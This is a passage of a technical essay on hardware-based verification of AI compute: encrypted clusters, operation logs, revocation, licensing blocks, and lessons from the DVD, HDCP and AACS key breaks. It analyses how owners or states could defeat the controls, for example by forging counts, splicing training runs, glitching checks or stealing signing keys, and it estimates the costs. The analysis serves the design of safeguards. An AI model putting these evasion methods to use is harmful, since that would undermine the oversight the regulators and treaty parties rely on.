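The multiplication is valid only if the methods fail independently. If the same dishonest technician maintains the cameras, the seals and the power sensors, three methods may provide little more protection than one. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state that wants to cheat will do so wherever the system is least likely to catch it, perhaps by building a secret data centre.

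### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Ansari's standard, that a state should be unable to tamper without leaving evidence, comes from nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks countries' accounts of their nuclear material against inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari sees chip registries, visits to data centres and power monitoring as the counterparts for AI. To hide tampering, a government would have to keep all of these consistent with one another, possibly for years.

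Such intrusive checks have precedents. Shavit notes that Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties because it could then be certain that the United States was observing the same limits. Inspectors can also keep some of their methods secret, as the IAEA does. A state may then decide not to tamper because it can't be sure which test its chips would have to pass.

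How much inspections deter cheating depends on the penalty as well as the chance of discovery. If the owner would gain *G* by cheating, would lose *L* if caught, and inspectors would catch it with probability *P*, inspection deters an owner who weighs only these amounts if

P × L > G

If inspectors check 300 of 100,000 chips and never miss tampering in the chips they check, a loss from being caught that is slightly larger than the gain from tampering should be enough to deter an owner from tampering with 1,000 chips. For ten chips, the loss has to be about 34 times the gain, and for one chip, about 330 times. A state that depends on foreign chips might lose that much if its suppliers cut it off, but a fine would rarely be so large.

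The comparison also has limits. Ansari notes that detectors at a border can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, whereas an AI chip gives off nothing comparable. A bomb also takes kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, so inspectors can tolerate small gaps in the accounts. The comparison works well for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips, but badly for key theft, where a single chip may be enough.

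The main objection is that evidence of tampering deters only those who fear being caught. Shavit's proposal explicitly assumes a covert adversary and treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. But a state can break the rules openly, as North Korea did in December 2002 when it cut the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA knew immediately, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

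## Isolating a tampered node

An owner who defies inspectors may refuse to hand over a chip that shows signs of tampering. The regulator can still try to isolate the node, meaning a single accelerator, or a server holding a few, in a larger cluster. To isolate it, the regulator and the other nodes stop accepting the node's signed claims, the other nodes cut their encrypted links to it, and the regulator decides which of its past reports still count. Each of these actions can happen without the others. For example, if nodes check one another's keys only when the cluster starts, a node could keep exchanging gradients after the regulator starts rejecting its reports.

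### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol for connecting nodes in their FlexHEG design (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). Each accelerator, or small group of accelerators, sits in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, and the node encrypts all data before it leaves the enclosure. A cluster forms in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which nodes may send data to which, using a unique identity for each device.
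2. Each guarantee processor works out from this map which nodes it will send data to.
3. It gets their public keys, either from an external governance system that has to approve the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each receiver's public key and sends out the results.
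6. Each receiver decrypts the session keys of the nodes that will send it data, and can check that those nodes have approval.
7. It loads these keys into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

Public-key cryptography is slow, so the nodes use it only to share session keys. They encrypt the training data and gradients with AES-GCM, a fast method in which sender and receiver use the same key. AES-GCM also adds a short tag to each message so that the receiver can detect changes.

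If a governance system handles step 3, it can exclude a tampered node from every future cluster by withholding approval. It also records which nodes work together, and some owners will dislike that. With stored tables, a tampered node can keep joining clusters until the other nodes load new tables.

### What one compromised node can read

Petrie and Aarne give each sender a single session key because AI chips often send the same data to many others. They acknowledge that this creates a weakness. Suppose node A sends data to nodes B, C and X, and an attacker has extracted the keys inside X. The attacker can then use A's session key to decrypt everything A sends, including messages meant only for B. The attacker must also record the traffic, which is easy for an owner who controls the cables and switches.

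The same is true of every other node that sends data to X. In a rack of 72 accelerators that all exchange data directly, one compromised accelerator exposes the traffic of the other 71. If the accelerators form a ring and each receives data from only one neighbour, the compromised accelerator exposes only that neighbour's traffic.

An owner training its own model gains little from reading the traffic between nodes, but one hosting somebody else's model could gain a lot, because nodes in some set-ups send one another pieces of the model's weights. A thief who had compromised the node holding one piece might collect the rest from the network.

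X may also be able to impersonate A, because anyone with A's session key can calculate a valid tag for a message that A never sent. The attacker still has to insert the message into the network in A's place, but B can't tell from the tag that A didn't send it. The attacker could use this to feed a saved model into an honest node under A's name, or to send B corrupted gradients that would be blamed on A.

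### Separate keys, signatures and new keys

A separate key for each pair of nodes would fix both problems, since X could then read only messages addressed to X and send them only as X. If *n* nodes all exchange data directly, they need

n(n − 1) / 2

keys, which is 2,556 for a rack of 72 and about five billion for a cluster of 100,000. Storage is not the obstacle, because each node in the larger cluster would hold only 99,999 keys, or about 3 megabytes. The cost comes from sending one message to many nodes. With a shared key, A can encrypt a one-gigabyte message once and let a switch copy it to 71 receivers. With separate keys, A has to encrypt and send 71 different versions, or pass the data along from node to node.

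This drawback may matter less than Petrie and Aarne's choice suggests. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) notes that Nvidia's confidential mode already prevents Nvidia's switches from doing this kind of copying, so software used in that mode has to work without it.

Some switches also add up gradients in transit, which requires decrypting them. Petrie and Aarne would make such switches full members of the encrypted cluster. A compromised switch could then read the traffic of every node that used it to add up gradients, even with separate keys.

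Petrie and Aarne propose periodic signatures as a remedy. A would use its private key to sign a digest of everything it had sent since the last signature, and B would compare this with what it had received. X doesn't have A's private key, so it can't forge the signature. One signature can cover any amount of data, which keeps the overhead low, but B can't detect a forgery until the next signature. An H100 can exchange hundreds of gigabytes in the second between two signatures, and B may already have used the false data by then. Lost packets would also cause mismatches between honest nodes unless the protocol allowed for them. Signatures also don't stop X from reading A's traffic.

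Frequent re-keying, in which nodes replace their session keys every hour or so, helps if an attacker copied the keys once and then lost access. It doesn't help while X is an accepted member, because X receives every new key in step 5. Once somebody identifies X, re-keying cuts it off. Every node that sends data to X must choose a new key and distribute it to all its receivers except X, and every node that receives data from X must delete X's key. In a cluster of 100,000 nodes that all exchange data directly, each node would encrypt its new key 99,998 times. At an assumed 1,000 encryptions a second, this would take about 100 seconds.

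A cluster could also issue each new key only after a fresh attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that requires each machine to attest again about every 72 minutes. On that schedule, a node that failed would lose its links within that time, but an attacker who can forge the host processor's attestation would pass every check.

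New keys and fresh attestations do not protect messages an attacker has already recorded. In step 5, A encrypts its session key with X's long-lived public key. An attacker who stores the traffic and later extracts X's private key can decrypt all the session keys A sent to X, and then everything A encrypted with them. Designers can prevent this by having the nodes agree on each session key using temporary secrets that they delete afterwards, as modern web browsers do.

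### What encryption costs

All these remedies assume that the nodes can afford to encrypt their links. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, mentioned earlier, encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink (Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators) would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. An H100 exchanges data with its own memory much faster, at about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so encrypting that traffic would take

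(3,000 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 11%

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) had also arrived at about 3% for NVLink, but it left out calculating the tags. Only the overhead of encrypting the links matters for isolation, because encrypted memory protects a node from probes between its processor and memory, but a compromised node can decrypt its own memory.

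Asad and Grunseid have since run the same jobs with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200s to measure how much encrypted links slow it down. Training was 10 to 13% slower, which they attribute entirely to encrypted exchanges between the GPUs. Answering users' requests was 1 to 3% slower with well-configured software, but could be 30 to 40% slower with unsuitable settings. The training figure is probably higher than the 3% estimate because the estimate counts only arithmetic, while a real training run also loses time when accelerators wait for data.

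Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners might tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. By that standard, a 10 to 13% slowdown would be too much for ordinary regulation but might be acceptable under a treaty. The measurements cover only one server, so they exclude any slowdown from encrypting traffic between servers. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not test whether the encryption withstands attack.

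In an appendix, Petrie and Aarne describe an option that needs less computation, in which the nodes authenticate only a secret random selection of messages. If the nodes check one block of data in 100, an attacker who changes a single block escapes 99% of the time, but one who changes 500 blocks is almost always caught. However, the data would travel unencrypted, so anyone with access to the cables could read it.

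### When a false count spreads

Encrypted links also carry the interlocks' logs of operations. An interlock that receives a log keeps the higher count for each accelerator, then adds up these counts to get the total for anything it exports.

This rule protects well against undercounting. If X reports that A has done nothing, B keeps the higher figure it received directly from A. But this only works if the higher figure has reached B. Suppose four nodes, A, B, C and X, each perform 1,000 operations. X reports zero for itself and deletes all the entries it received from the others.

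| How the data travels | Node that exports the result | Total reported (true total 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| All four exchange data directly | A | 3,000 |
| In a chain from A to B to X to C | C | 1,000 |
| By any route | X | 0 |

The tampered node, X, can falsify only its own entry if the other nodes' counts can reach the exporting node by another route. It can falsify the total if all the data must pass through it or if it exports the result itself.

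Most large training runs mix data among all the nodes, which favours the regulator. But Petrie and Aarne mention that intermediate nodes could summarise groups of counts to keep the logs short. If one node summarised the work of 1,000 others, compromising it would hide the work of all 1,000. The full log for a million accelerators is about 30 megabytes, which seems small enough to justify keeping it to avoid this risk.

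Comparing logs, as suggested earlier, would expose a false export. If the governance system approved the cluster's connections in step 3, it can identify which nodes' logs to compare. A certificate that lists one accelerator is clearly suspicious if 29,000 had permission to work together.

X could also overstate counts. If it claims that A has performed 10^26 operations, the rule spreads the false figure to every node, and no later message can lower it. In a cluster that stops at a fixed limit, one compromised node could halt everyone's work. If each interlock signed its own entry, X could overstate only its own count, and the regulator could reject any entry higher than one chip could have achieved. Signatures of 64 bytes each would add 64 megabytes to a log of a million entries, and the nodes would have to check them.

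### Recomputing a sample

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor checks its accelerator by recomputing random portions of the output. If an attacker controls both the processor and the accelerator, the check has to run on another node or on computers that the regulator trusts. The suspect node must also commit to its results, for instance by sending a hash, before the checker reveals which ones it has chosen.

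If the checker repeats a share *c* of the operations and *f* of them are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is

(1 − c)^f

If 1% of operations are checked and 500 are false, the chance of missing all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be able to check the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main processing blocks, or about 0.5%. At that rate, it would miss all 500 false operations about 7% of the time.

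*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies the idea to training on ordinary GPUs. A trusted processor recomputes the gradients for a few randomly chosen steps, because the processor is far too slow to repeat them all. It stops training if a result differs too much from the GPUs' result, and releases the final model only after finishing all queued checks.

Random checks work badly against an attacker who needs to falsify only a few training steps. Baker and colleagues describe how an owner could join the records of two different training runs and present them as one. Every step is genuine except the one at the join, so checking a random 1% of steps misses the false one 99% of the time. They suggest also running a test that takes little compute on every step, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

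An owner could also submit "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data. Rerunning this code would reproduce the declared result, so the checker would have to examine the code too. A node that did all its declared work correctly, plus some secret work, would pass every recomputation.

Honest nodes may fail a check because of rounding. With numbers rounded to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Accelerators add up millions of numbers in an order that can vary between chip models and software versions. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is difficult to deploy in optimised training. If honest nodes failed one check in a million and each of 100,000 nodes went through 1,000 checks a day, the regulator would have to deal with about 100 false accusations a day.

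The checker can tolerate small differences, but an attacker may hide changes within the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a possible solution for running finished models. It reports predicting the exact outputs of language models on four Nvidia accelerators, including the A100 and H100. A checker could then require an exact match even when it used a different type of chip.

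### Reports the regulator has already accepted

When a regulator discovers a compromised node, it usually doesn't know when the compromise began, so the safe course is to doubt everything the node has reported since its last reliable inspection. Someone with a stolen key can also sign reports with false dates, so the regulator needs its own record of when it received each report, or at least a hash of the report.

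*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies a strict rule to software audits. If the maker revokes a compromised version of the platform, every certificate issued under that version becomes invalid, and the computation must be rerun on a repaired platform. This is reasonable for a short audit, but repeating a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the price assumed earlier.

To count operations, the regulator can replace the tampered node's reports with the most operations the node could have performed. An H100 can perform about 3.2 × 10^21 useful operations in three months, which would add only 0.003% to a run of 10^26 operations. If the node kept its inputs and results, another H100 could repeat 1% of the three months' work in about 22 hours.

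Reports that relied on the node to verify other nodes are harder to correct. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes how guarantee processors could combine detailed "receipts" from many devices into more general claims, for example by reducing a full training history to a statement that the model took fewer than a certain number of operations. This protects the developer's secrets, but the statement no longer shows which nodes it relied on. To correct it later, the regulator would need the original receipts, so owners should have to keep them, perhaps encrypted.

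Evidence from outside the node also helps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the traffic-recording proposal mentioned earlier. Taps on the cables would hash everything entering or leaving the data centre, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate facility check it. The hashes don't depend on the suspect node, but they don't cover traffic between nodes inside the building.

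### Who can revoke a key

Revocation means declaring a key or device untrusted so that others stop accepting it. Nvidia currently makes that decision for its own GPUs. Gu and colleagues explain that software verifying a GPU's attestation follows a chain of five certificates and uses an online Nvidia service to check whether each one is still valid.

Rival states would be unlikely to leave this power with one American company. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip designer normally has the authority to sign firmware, so the parties to an agreement would also need a way to revoke the designer's keys. Petrie and Aarne propose that guarantee processors accept an update only if *k* out of *n* parties have signed it, and the parties could approve revocations in the same way. With three signatures required out of five, no single party could disable a rival's chips. But any three parties could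 block a revocation by refusing to sign, so an accused state would need only two allies to prevent one. One compromise would be to let two parties suspend a node for a few days and require four to exclude it permanently.

### Reaching chips that are offline

Many secure clusters have no internet connection, so their nodes can't use an online service to check one another's keys. *Atlas* (2026) addresses a similar problem for household and industrial devices by publishing compressed lists of revoked certificates that local equipment can check offline. A list for AI chips would hardly need compression, since a million 16-byte identities would take up only 16 megabytes. But the owner controls what reaches the cluster and can keep the new list out.

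Expiring licences can force the owner to deliver the revocation list. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence specify the oldest version of the rules a chip may run, and the same licence could specify the oldest acceptable revocation list. An untampered node would then stop working if the owner withheld the list for too long. Licences and lists can arrive by any channel, including a one-way link that lets no data out.

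The delay can be as long as the licence lasts. With three-month licences, an owner could keep a revoked node in the cluster for nearly three months. Weekly licences would reduce this to a week, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 5.2 million licences a year instead of 400,000. If the chips measured time by counting their own clock cycles, an owner could also leave some of them idle and save their licences for later.

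### Correcting a false accusation

A cluster could remove an honest node because of a rounding error, a faulty tamper sensor or an attempt to frame it. Shared session keys make framing easier, since a tampered node X can send bad gradients that appear to come from an honest node A. Periodic signatures would let A show that it never sent them, so a regulator should check those signatures before it revokes A's key.

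At $2 an hour, suspending one accelerator for two weeks while inspectors examine it would cost its owner about $670, while suspending a cluster of 100,000 would cost $67 million. If suspensions expired automatically unless the parties renewed them, a mistaken suspension would end even if the parties couldn't agree to lift it. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a permanent fallback that lets any chip return to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size. This would protect owners from abuse, but Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could force owners to repair a security flaw in the fallback.

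If inspectors clear the node, the regulator can take its key off the list. If the key did leak, the node needs a new one. A firmware update gives an AMD processor a new attestation key, as Asad and colleagues explain, but an attacker who has the chip's underlying secret can calculate the new key too. The device key in an H100's fuses can't be replaced, so the owner would have to retire the chip or accept that it can no longer prove its identity.

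### Chips that no longer need permission

Revocation works through other parties. Honest nodes refuse to connect to the tampered chip, developers refuse to send it weights, and the regulator refuses to issue it another licence. If an attacker has disabled the chip's licence check, a possibility O'Gara and colleagues discuss, refusing a new licence has no effect, and the chip keeps computing after its current one expires.

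Rejection by honest chips matters less if the owner of the freed chips can do without honest ones. An owner who has freed the 29,000 H100s needed for the frontier run described earlier can connect them with ordinary network equipment and train the model, even if every honest chip rejects the freed chips' keys. With fewer chips, isolation limits the owner to the freed chips' own computation. A thousand of them could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, which exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk but is far short of 10^26.

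### Damage that outlasts isolation

Once the honest nodes and the regulator stop accepting a node's key, the node can't join their clusters, receive new weights or have its new reports accepted. A location decoy also can't pass further checks with that key, but isolating the decoy doesn't recover the chip it was covering for.

A developer can often repair a corrupted training run, but the repair can be expensive. Removing X does not undo the errors that its false gradients have already caused, so the developer has to return to a version saved before the compromise. If that version is ten days old, a run on 29,000 chips loses about $14 million of computing. If the developer doesn't know when the errors began, it may have to go back much further.

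A false safety result can cause harm that correcting the result later won't undo. The regulator can withdraw its approval and order the developer to stop running the model, but it can't reverse what users have already done with it. If the developer has published the weights, the regulator also can't stop other people from running the model.

Stolen weights are equally hard to recover. Revoking the compromised chip's key keeps the next model from reaching that chip, but the stolen model can still run on any hardware with enough memory.

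## When one broken chip leads to many

Isolating tampered nodes is practical only while there are few of them. If what an attacker learns from one chip also defeats the rest, the regulator would have to isolate every chip of that model, including those of honest owners. A break can extend to the whole fleet in three ways. The chips may share a secret, so a copy taken from one works for all. They may share a flaw that software can exploit, so anyone with the right program can attack them. Or the attacker may have found a physical method that works on every chip of the model, though someone has to repeat it on each one.

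### The cost of the next chip

The cost of defeating *n* chips is roughly

F + c × n

where F is the cost of the research, including the chips ruined along the way, and *c* is the cost of applying the result to one more chip. With a shared secret or a software flaw, *c* is close to zero, so an attacker who has paid for the research can free a million chips almost as cheaply as ten. With a physical method, *c* includes equipment, labour and breakages.

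As an illustration, suppose that the research costs $50 million, that each further chip costs $5,000, and that the owner wants the 29,000 H100s needed for a frontier training run. The total is

$50 million + ($5,000 × 29,000) = $195 million

At $30,000 each, the chips cost $870 million, so tampering would add 22% to the hardware cost. These figures are assumptions, and the real value of *c* for a well-protected accelerator is very uncertain.

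For an attack on this scale, a designer gains more by raising *c* than by raising F. Doubling the research cost would bring the total to $245 million, while doubling the cost per chip would bring it to $340 million. Breakages matter even more. If tampering ruins a share *s* of the chips and each chip costs *p*, each success costs

(c + s × p) / (1 − s)

If one chip in five is ruined, this comes to $13,750, and the total rises to $449 million. If half are ruined, it comes to $40,000, and the total is $1.2 billion.

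An attacker may pay more to unlock chips than the chips themselves cost, because some attackers can't buy unrestricted chips at any price. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly against a secret project that has a $1 billion budget and aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. After spending $50 million on research, such a project could spend $95,000 on each of 10,000 chips.

### DVD: one key for a whole product

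Film studios faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted millions of players to decrypt films without letting the players' owners copy them. A disc key unlocks the film on a DVD. The disc carries an encrypted copy of this key for each player key that the industry has issued, and every player holds a few player keys that can unlock a copy. A CNN report summarised by Linux Today put the number of keys on each disc at about 400. According to *A Survey of Digital Rights Management Technologies*, all players of the same model shared a key.

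In 1999 hackers obtained the key of a software DVD player made by Xing Technologies and released DeCSS, a program that could copy almost any DVD. Patrizio (1999) reported in *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch* that Xing had neglected to encrypt the key.

The industry could have left Xing's key off future discs, but then Xing's customers could not have watched new films, and the copying would have continued because hackers could use one player key to find others. Once they had used Xing's key to recover a disc key, they could test a guess at another player key by checking whether it unlocked the same disc key. Player keys were only 40 bits long, so there were about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a computer testing ten million a second could try them all in about 30 hours. According to Widescreen Review, the hackers could work out up to 170 more keys. On 8 November 1999, *Cryptanalysis of Contents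 Scrambling System* (1999) described weaknesses in the cipher that made player keys unnecessary.

Most people who copied DVDs didn't know how the encryption worked. *DVD Encryption Broken*, on Schneier on Security, pointed out that only one person has to break the encryption, because that person can write software for everyone else.

### HDCP: forty keys reveal the rest

HDCP, which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television, gave each device its own key. This should have contained the damage from one leak, but the authority that issued the keys calculated all of them from a single master secret, using only multiplication and addition.

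Felten (2006), in *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*, explains the flaw with a small example. Each device has four secret numbers and a public rule for adding two of them. (Real devices have 40 numbers and add 20.)

| Device | Secret numbers | Public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 26, 19, 12, 7 | Add the 1st and 2nd |
| Bob | 13, 13, 22, 5 | Add the 2nd and 4th |
| Charlie | 22, 16, 5, 19 | Add the 1st and 3rd |
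| Diane | 10, 21, 11, 14 | Add the 2nd and 3rd |

When Alice and Bob connect, they exchange rules. Alice applies Bob's rule to her own numbers and gets 19 + 7 = 26. Bob applies Alice's rule to his numbers and gets 13 + 13 = 26. They now share a key, 26, which an eavesdropper who heard only the rules can't calculate. The authority chose the numbers so that this works for every pair of devices.

Suppose an attacker has extracted the numbers from these four devices and wants those of a fifth, Ed, whose public rule is to add the 1st and 4th. Call Ed's secret numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. If Alice connected to Ed, she would get 26 + 7 = 33, and Ed would get x₁ + x₂. The two results have to match, so x₁ + x₂ = 33. Bob, Charlie and Diane provide three more equations:

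x₂ + x₄ = 18

x₁ + x₃ = 41

x₂ + x₃ = 24

The only solution is 25, 8, 16 and 10. The attacker can now impersonate Ed without ever having touched Ed.

In the real system, the master secret is a table S of 40 × 40 numbers. If *v* is a device's public rule, written as a list of ones and zeros, its secret numbers are

u = S × v

Each device an attacker opens provides one known pair of *u* and *v*, and about 40 suitable pairs are enough to solve for *S*. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, published by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues in 2001, describes this attack and reports that the calculation takes seconds. Forty devices chosen at random are enough only 30% of the time, but 50 almost always are. An attacker might not have to open any devices, since a manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys from the authority for $16,000.

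HDCP also had a revocation list, but the attack made it useless because anyone who knows S can calculate keys for new devices that are not on the list. Crosby and colleagues described a fake television that sends the player's public rule back to it and calculates the matching secret numbers on the spot, so no revocation list can exclude it.

The designers wanted HDCP to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates (small circuits of a few transistors each), so they invented their own cryptography. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard methods would have fitted into 30,000. Five years later, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), a blog post from Princeton University's technology policy centre, observed that the warning did not seem to have changed the industry's plans.

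According to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, somebody posted the HDCP master secret online in September 2010, and Intel, whose subsidiary ran the licensing authority, confirmed that it was genuine. In the announcement of a conference talk, Chaos Computer Club's *The master key* (2024), people claim to have derived the secret using public sources and fairly cheap hardware.

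HDCP's first version had failed as a security system, but Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* predicted little change for consumers, because mainstream manufacturers would probably keep buying licences. Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) noted that using the master secret also required special hardware, whereas anyone could download DeCSS. Intel threatened legal action against anyone who sold unauthorised devices. Large cloud companies might similarly keep obeying a chip regulator after somebody had broken its cryptography, since they have contracts and reputations to protect, but a smuggler or a hostile state would not.

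### AACS: separate keys that the authority can revoke

The designers of AACS, the system for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, avoided both mistakes. Jin and Lotspiech (2007) explain that each device has its own set of secret keys. Each disc carries a block of data that lets every approved device, but no revoked one, recover the key to the film.

In a simplified version, the authority arranges 1,048,576 players at the ends of a tree that forks 20 times. Each branch has its own key, and each player holds the keys of the branches that lead to it. To exclude one player, the authority encrypts the film's key separately with the keys of the 20 branches that together lead to all the other players, which work as before. AACS uses a more compact arrangement with the same effect.

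Hackers still extracted keys through software players on ordinary computers. By April 2007 they had enough to decrypt every disc sold up to then, according to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007). The authority had the affected companies issue new versions of their players, because blacklisting the existing ones would also have locked out honest customers. CDRinfo reported that instructions for getting around one of the new versions soon appeared online, along with a workaround that used an Xbox 360 disc drive.

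Revocation also requires the authority to know which player's keys were leaked. Princeton CITP's *AACS* describes how an attacker could keep a player's keys private and publish only the keys to individual films. Anyone with those discs could decrypt them, and the authority would not immediately learn which player to revoke. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS* says the system has a method for tracing leaked keys, but it works only in some circumstances.

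Under AACS, the copy protection suffered a series of temporary breaks instead of a permanent one, but each was still serious because any approved player can decrypt any film. A developer who releases model weights to every chip that passes attestation faces much the same risk. Location checks are safer because each device key can be used to verify only its own chip.

This advantage depends on how the maker generates and stores the device keys. If each key is independently random, opening any number of chips reveals nothing about the key in another. If the factory calculates every key from one master secret, or keeps a copy of every key, someone who steals either can impersonate chips that nobody has opened.

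The maker also holds a key that it uses to certify device keys as genuine. A thief who stole it could certify keys for chips that don't exist, much as HDCP's attackers could create keys for nonexistent televisions. A regulator could guard against this by keeping a list of the keys it accepts instead of a list of those it rejects. For four million chips with 32-byte public keys, the list would be only 128 megabytes. The regulator could use it to detect nonexistent chips, but not copies of real ones.

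### Flaws that software can exploit

Chips with independent keys can still run identical firmware, so a mistake in that firmware is present in all of them. Opening one chip can help an attacker find the mistake. The researchers who glitched Nvidia's Tegra X2, for example, read out start-up code that the chip normally hides. If they had found a flaw in that code that software could exploit, attackers could have used it on other Tegra X2 chips without glitching them. By contrast, the voltage glitch on AMD's server processors required equipment in every machine.

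Petrie and Aarne therefore want governance hardware to be fully secure against attacks that don't require opening the device, since these are the ones that scale. For invasive attacks, they ask only for resistance.

The maker can repair a firmware flaw with a signed update, and rollback protection then stops the chip from returning to the old version. But a hostile owner may refuse to install the update. The maker can make the next licence conditional on installing it, but this has no effect on an owner who has already used the flaw to disable the licence check. The maker can't repair a flaw in read-only start-up code.

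One defence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. O'Gara and colleagues recommend it for the most critical parts of a system, since fully verifying a whole system is probably not feasible. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on the small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs appears to have such a proof. Even a correct proof assumes that the hardware executes each instruction properly, and fault injection breaks that assumption. Formal verification could therefore largely prevent software attacks but still leave chips vulnerable to physical ones.

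### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch, the design with thousands of small security blocks, aims to make *c* as large as possible. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number as a challenge, which the owner forwards to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
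4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops working.

Each block also performs a small task that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first bit of an address. Cutting out a block therefore damages the chip. Petrie argues that this design reverses the usual situation, in which an attacker needs only one success, because the attacker has to defeat the blocks one after another without breaking what they do.

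The main design stores no secret, so opening one chip does not help anyone forge licences for another. But each challenge is a random number, which doesn't identify the chip that produced it. A company with 10,000 registered chips, 100 of them broken, could submit challenges from 100 smuggled chips in their place. The authority can still limit how many licences the company gets.

Petrie estimates that each block would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The estimate starts from a published circuit for elliptic-curve signatures, which needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. HDCP's designers had a similar number of gates to work with and could not fit standard public-key cryptography into them.

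Ansari doubted that such small blocks leave enough room for defences against glitches and side channels. The doubt is reasonable but does not rule out the design. Side-channel protection hides secrets, and the main type of block has none, so it mostly needs protection against faults. The blocks could also be larger. At five times the size, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5% of the transistors, and 1,000 would take up only 0.25%.

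Repeated glitches are a more serious worry. The random timing Petrie proposes should stop one glitch from catching all the blocks, but a block that wrongly accepts a false licence keeps its allowance while the attacker tries again on the others. Suppose each glitch reaches all 10,000 blocks and has a 1% chance of making each one accept a false licence. If failed attempts had no consequences, the attacker would need only about 1,000 attempts to make every block accept one at least once. Petrie also suggests detectors that reset a block's allowance after a suspected glitch. The design probably depends more on these detectors than on the number of blocks, because they can undo the attacker's earlier successes.

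### Stealing the authority's signing key

Since the chips hold no secret, the most valuable secret in the system is the private key the authority uses to sign licences. A thief who copied it could license every chip that accepts its signatures, for as long as the chip lasted, without opening any of them. The cost per chip would again be almost zero. Revoking the key would not help, because the matching public key is built into the silicon, so chips already sold would keep accepting licences signed with the stolen key.

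The authority has to keep the key in regular use on machines that receive requests from outside, so it can't simply lock the key in a vault. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Licences that lasted longer would reduce the number. The authority could also sign one digest that covers many challenges, but each block would then have to check that its own challenge was included. The key would still be in regular use in both cases.

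Losing the key would also be a disaster, because every chip would stop when its last licence ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

A quorum reduces both risks. Suppose five organisations each hold a separate key and a licence needs signatures from any three. A thief then has to rob three of them, and licences can still be issued if two keys are lost. If each organisation has a 2% chance per year of having its key stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least three in the same year is about 0.008%, or once in 13,000 years. The real risk would be higher if all five stored their keys in the same model of security device, since one flaw could expose them all. The organisations would also have to replace a stolen key before a thief obtained two more, which is hard when the public keys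 are in the silicon.

Like revocation, a quorum creates a political risk, because any three of the five could shut down a country's chips by refusing to sign its licences.

Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split into 20 batches of 50,000, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 at most. That is still more than a frontier run needs, so it matters who owns the chips in each batch. If the maker mixed the batches evenly among its customers, an owner of 100,000 chips would have about 5,000 from each batch and would need six stolen keys to free 29,000. The keys would also have to be stored in different places so that one burglary couldn't yield them all.

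Batch keys also conflict with Petrie's plan to put the public key in the pattern of the chip itself, so that nobody can set it wrongly after manufacture. Every batch would then need at least one different mask. Writing the key into fuses would be more convenient, but somebody would have to make sure the factory wrote the right one.

The maker's firmware-signing key needs the same care, since a thief could use it to replace any governance function that runs in firmware.

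### Can a state tamper on an industrial scale?

Ansari considers it "economically implausible even for highly capable actors" to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. Whether this is true depends mainly on how much work each chip takes.

Suppose again that one edit with a focused ion beam takes a working day, and that a single cut disables the licence check. A $1 million machine that runs 250 days a year for five years costs $800 a day. With $400 a day for an operator, *c* is $1,200. Editing 29,000 chips would occupy 116 machines for a year and cost about $35 million, which many governments could afford. If the cut ruined one chip in five, each success would cost $9,000, including the ruined chips, and the total of about $260 million would still be less than a third of the price of the chips.

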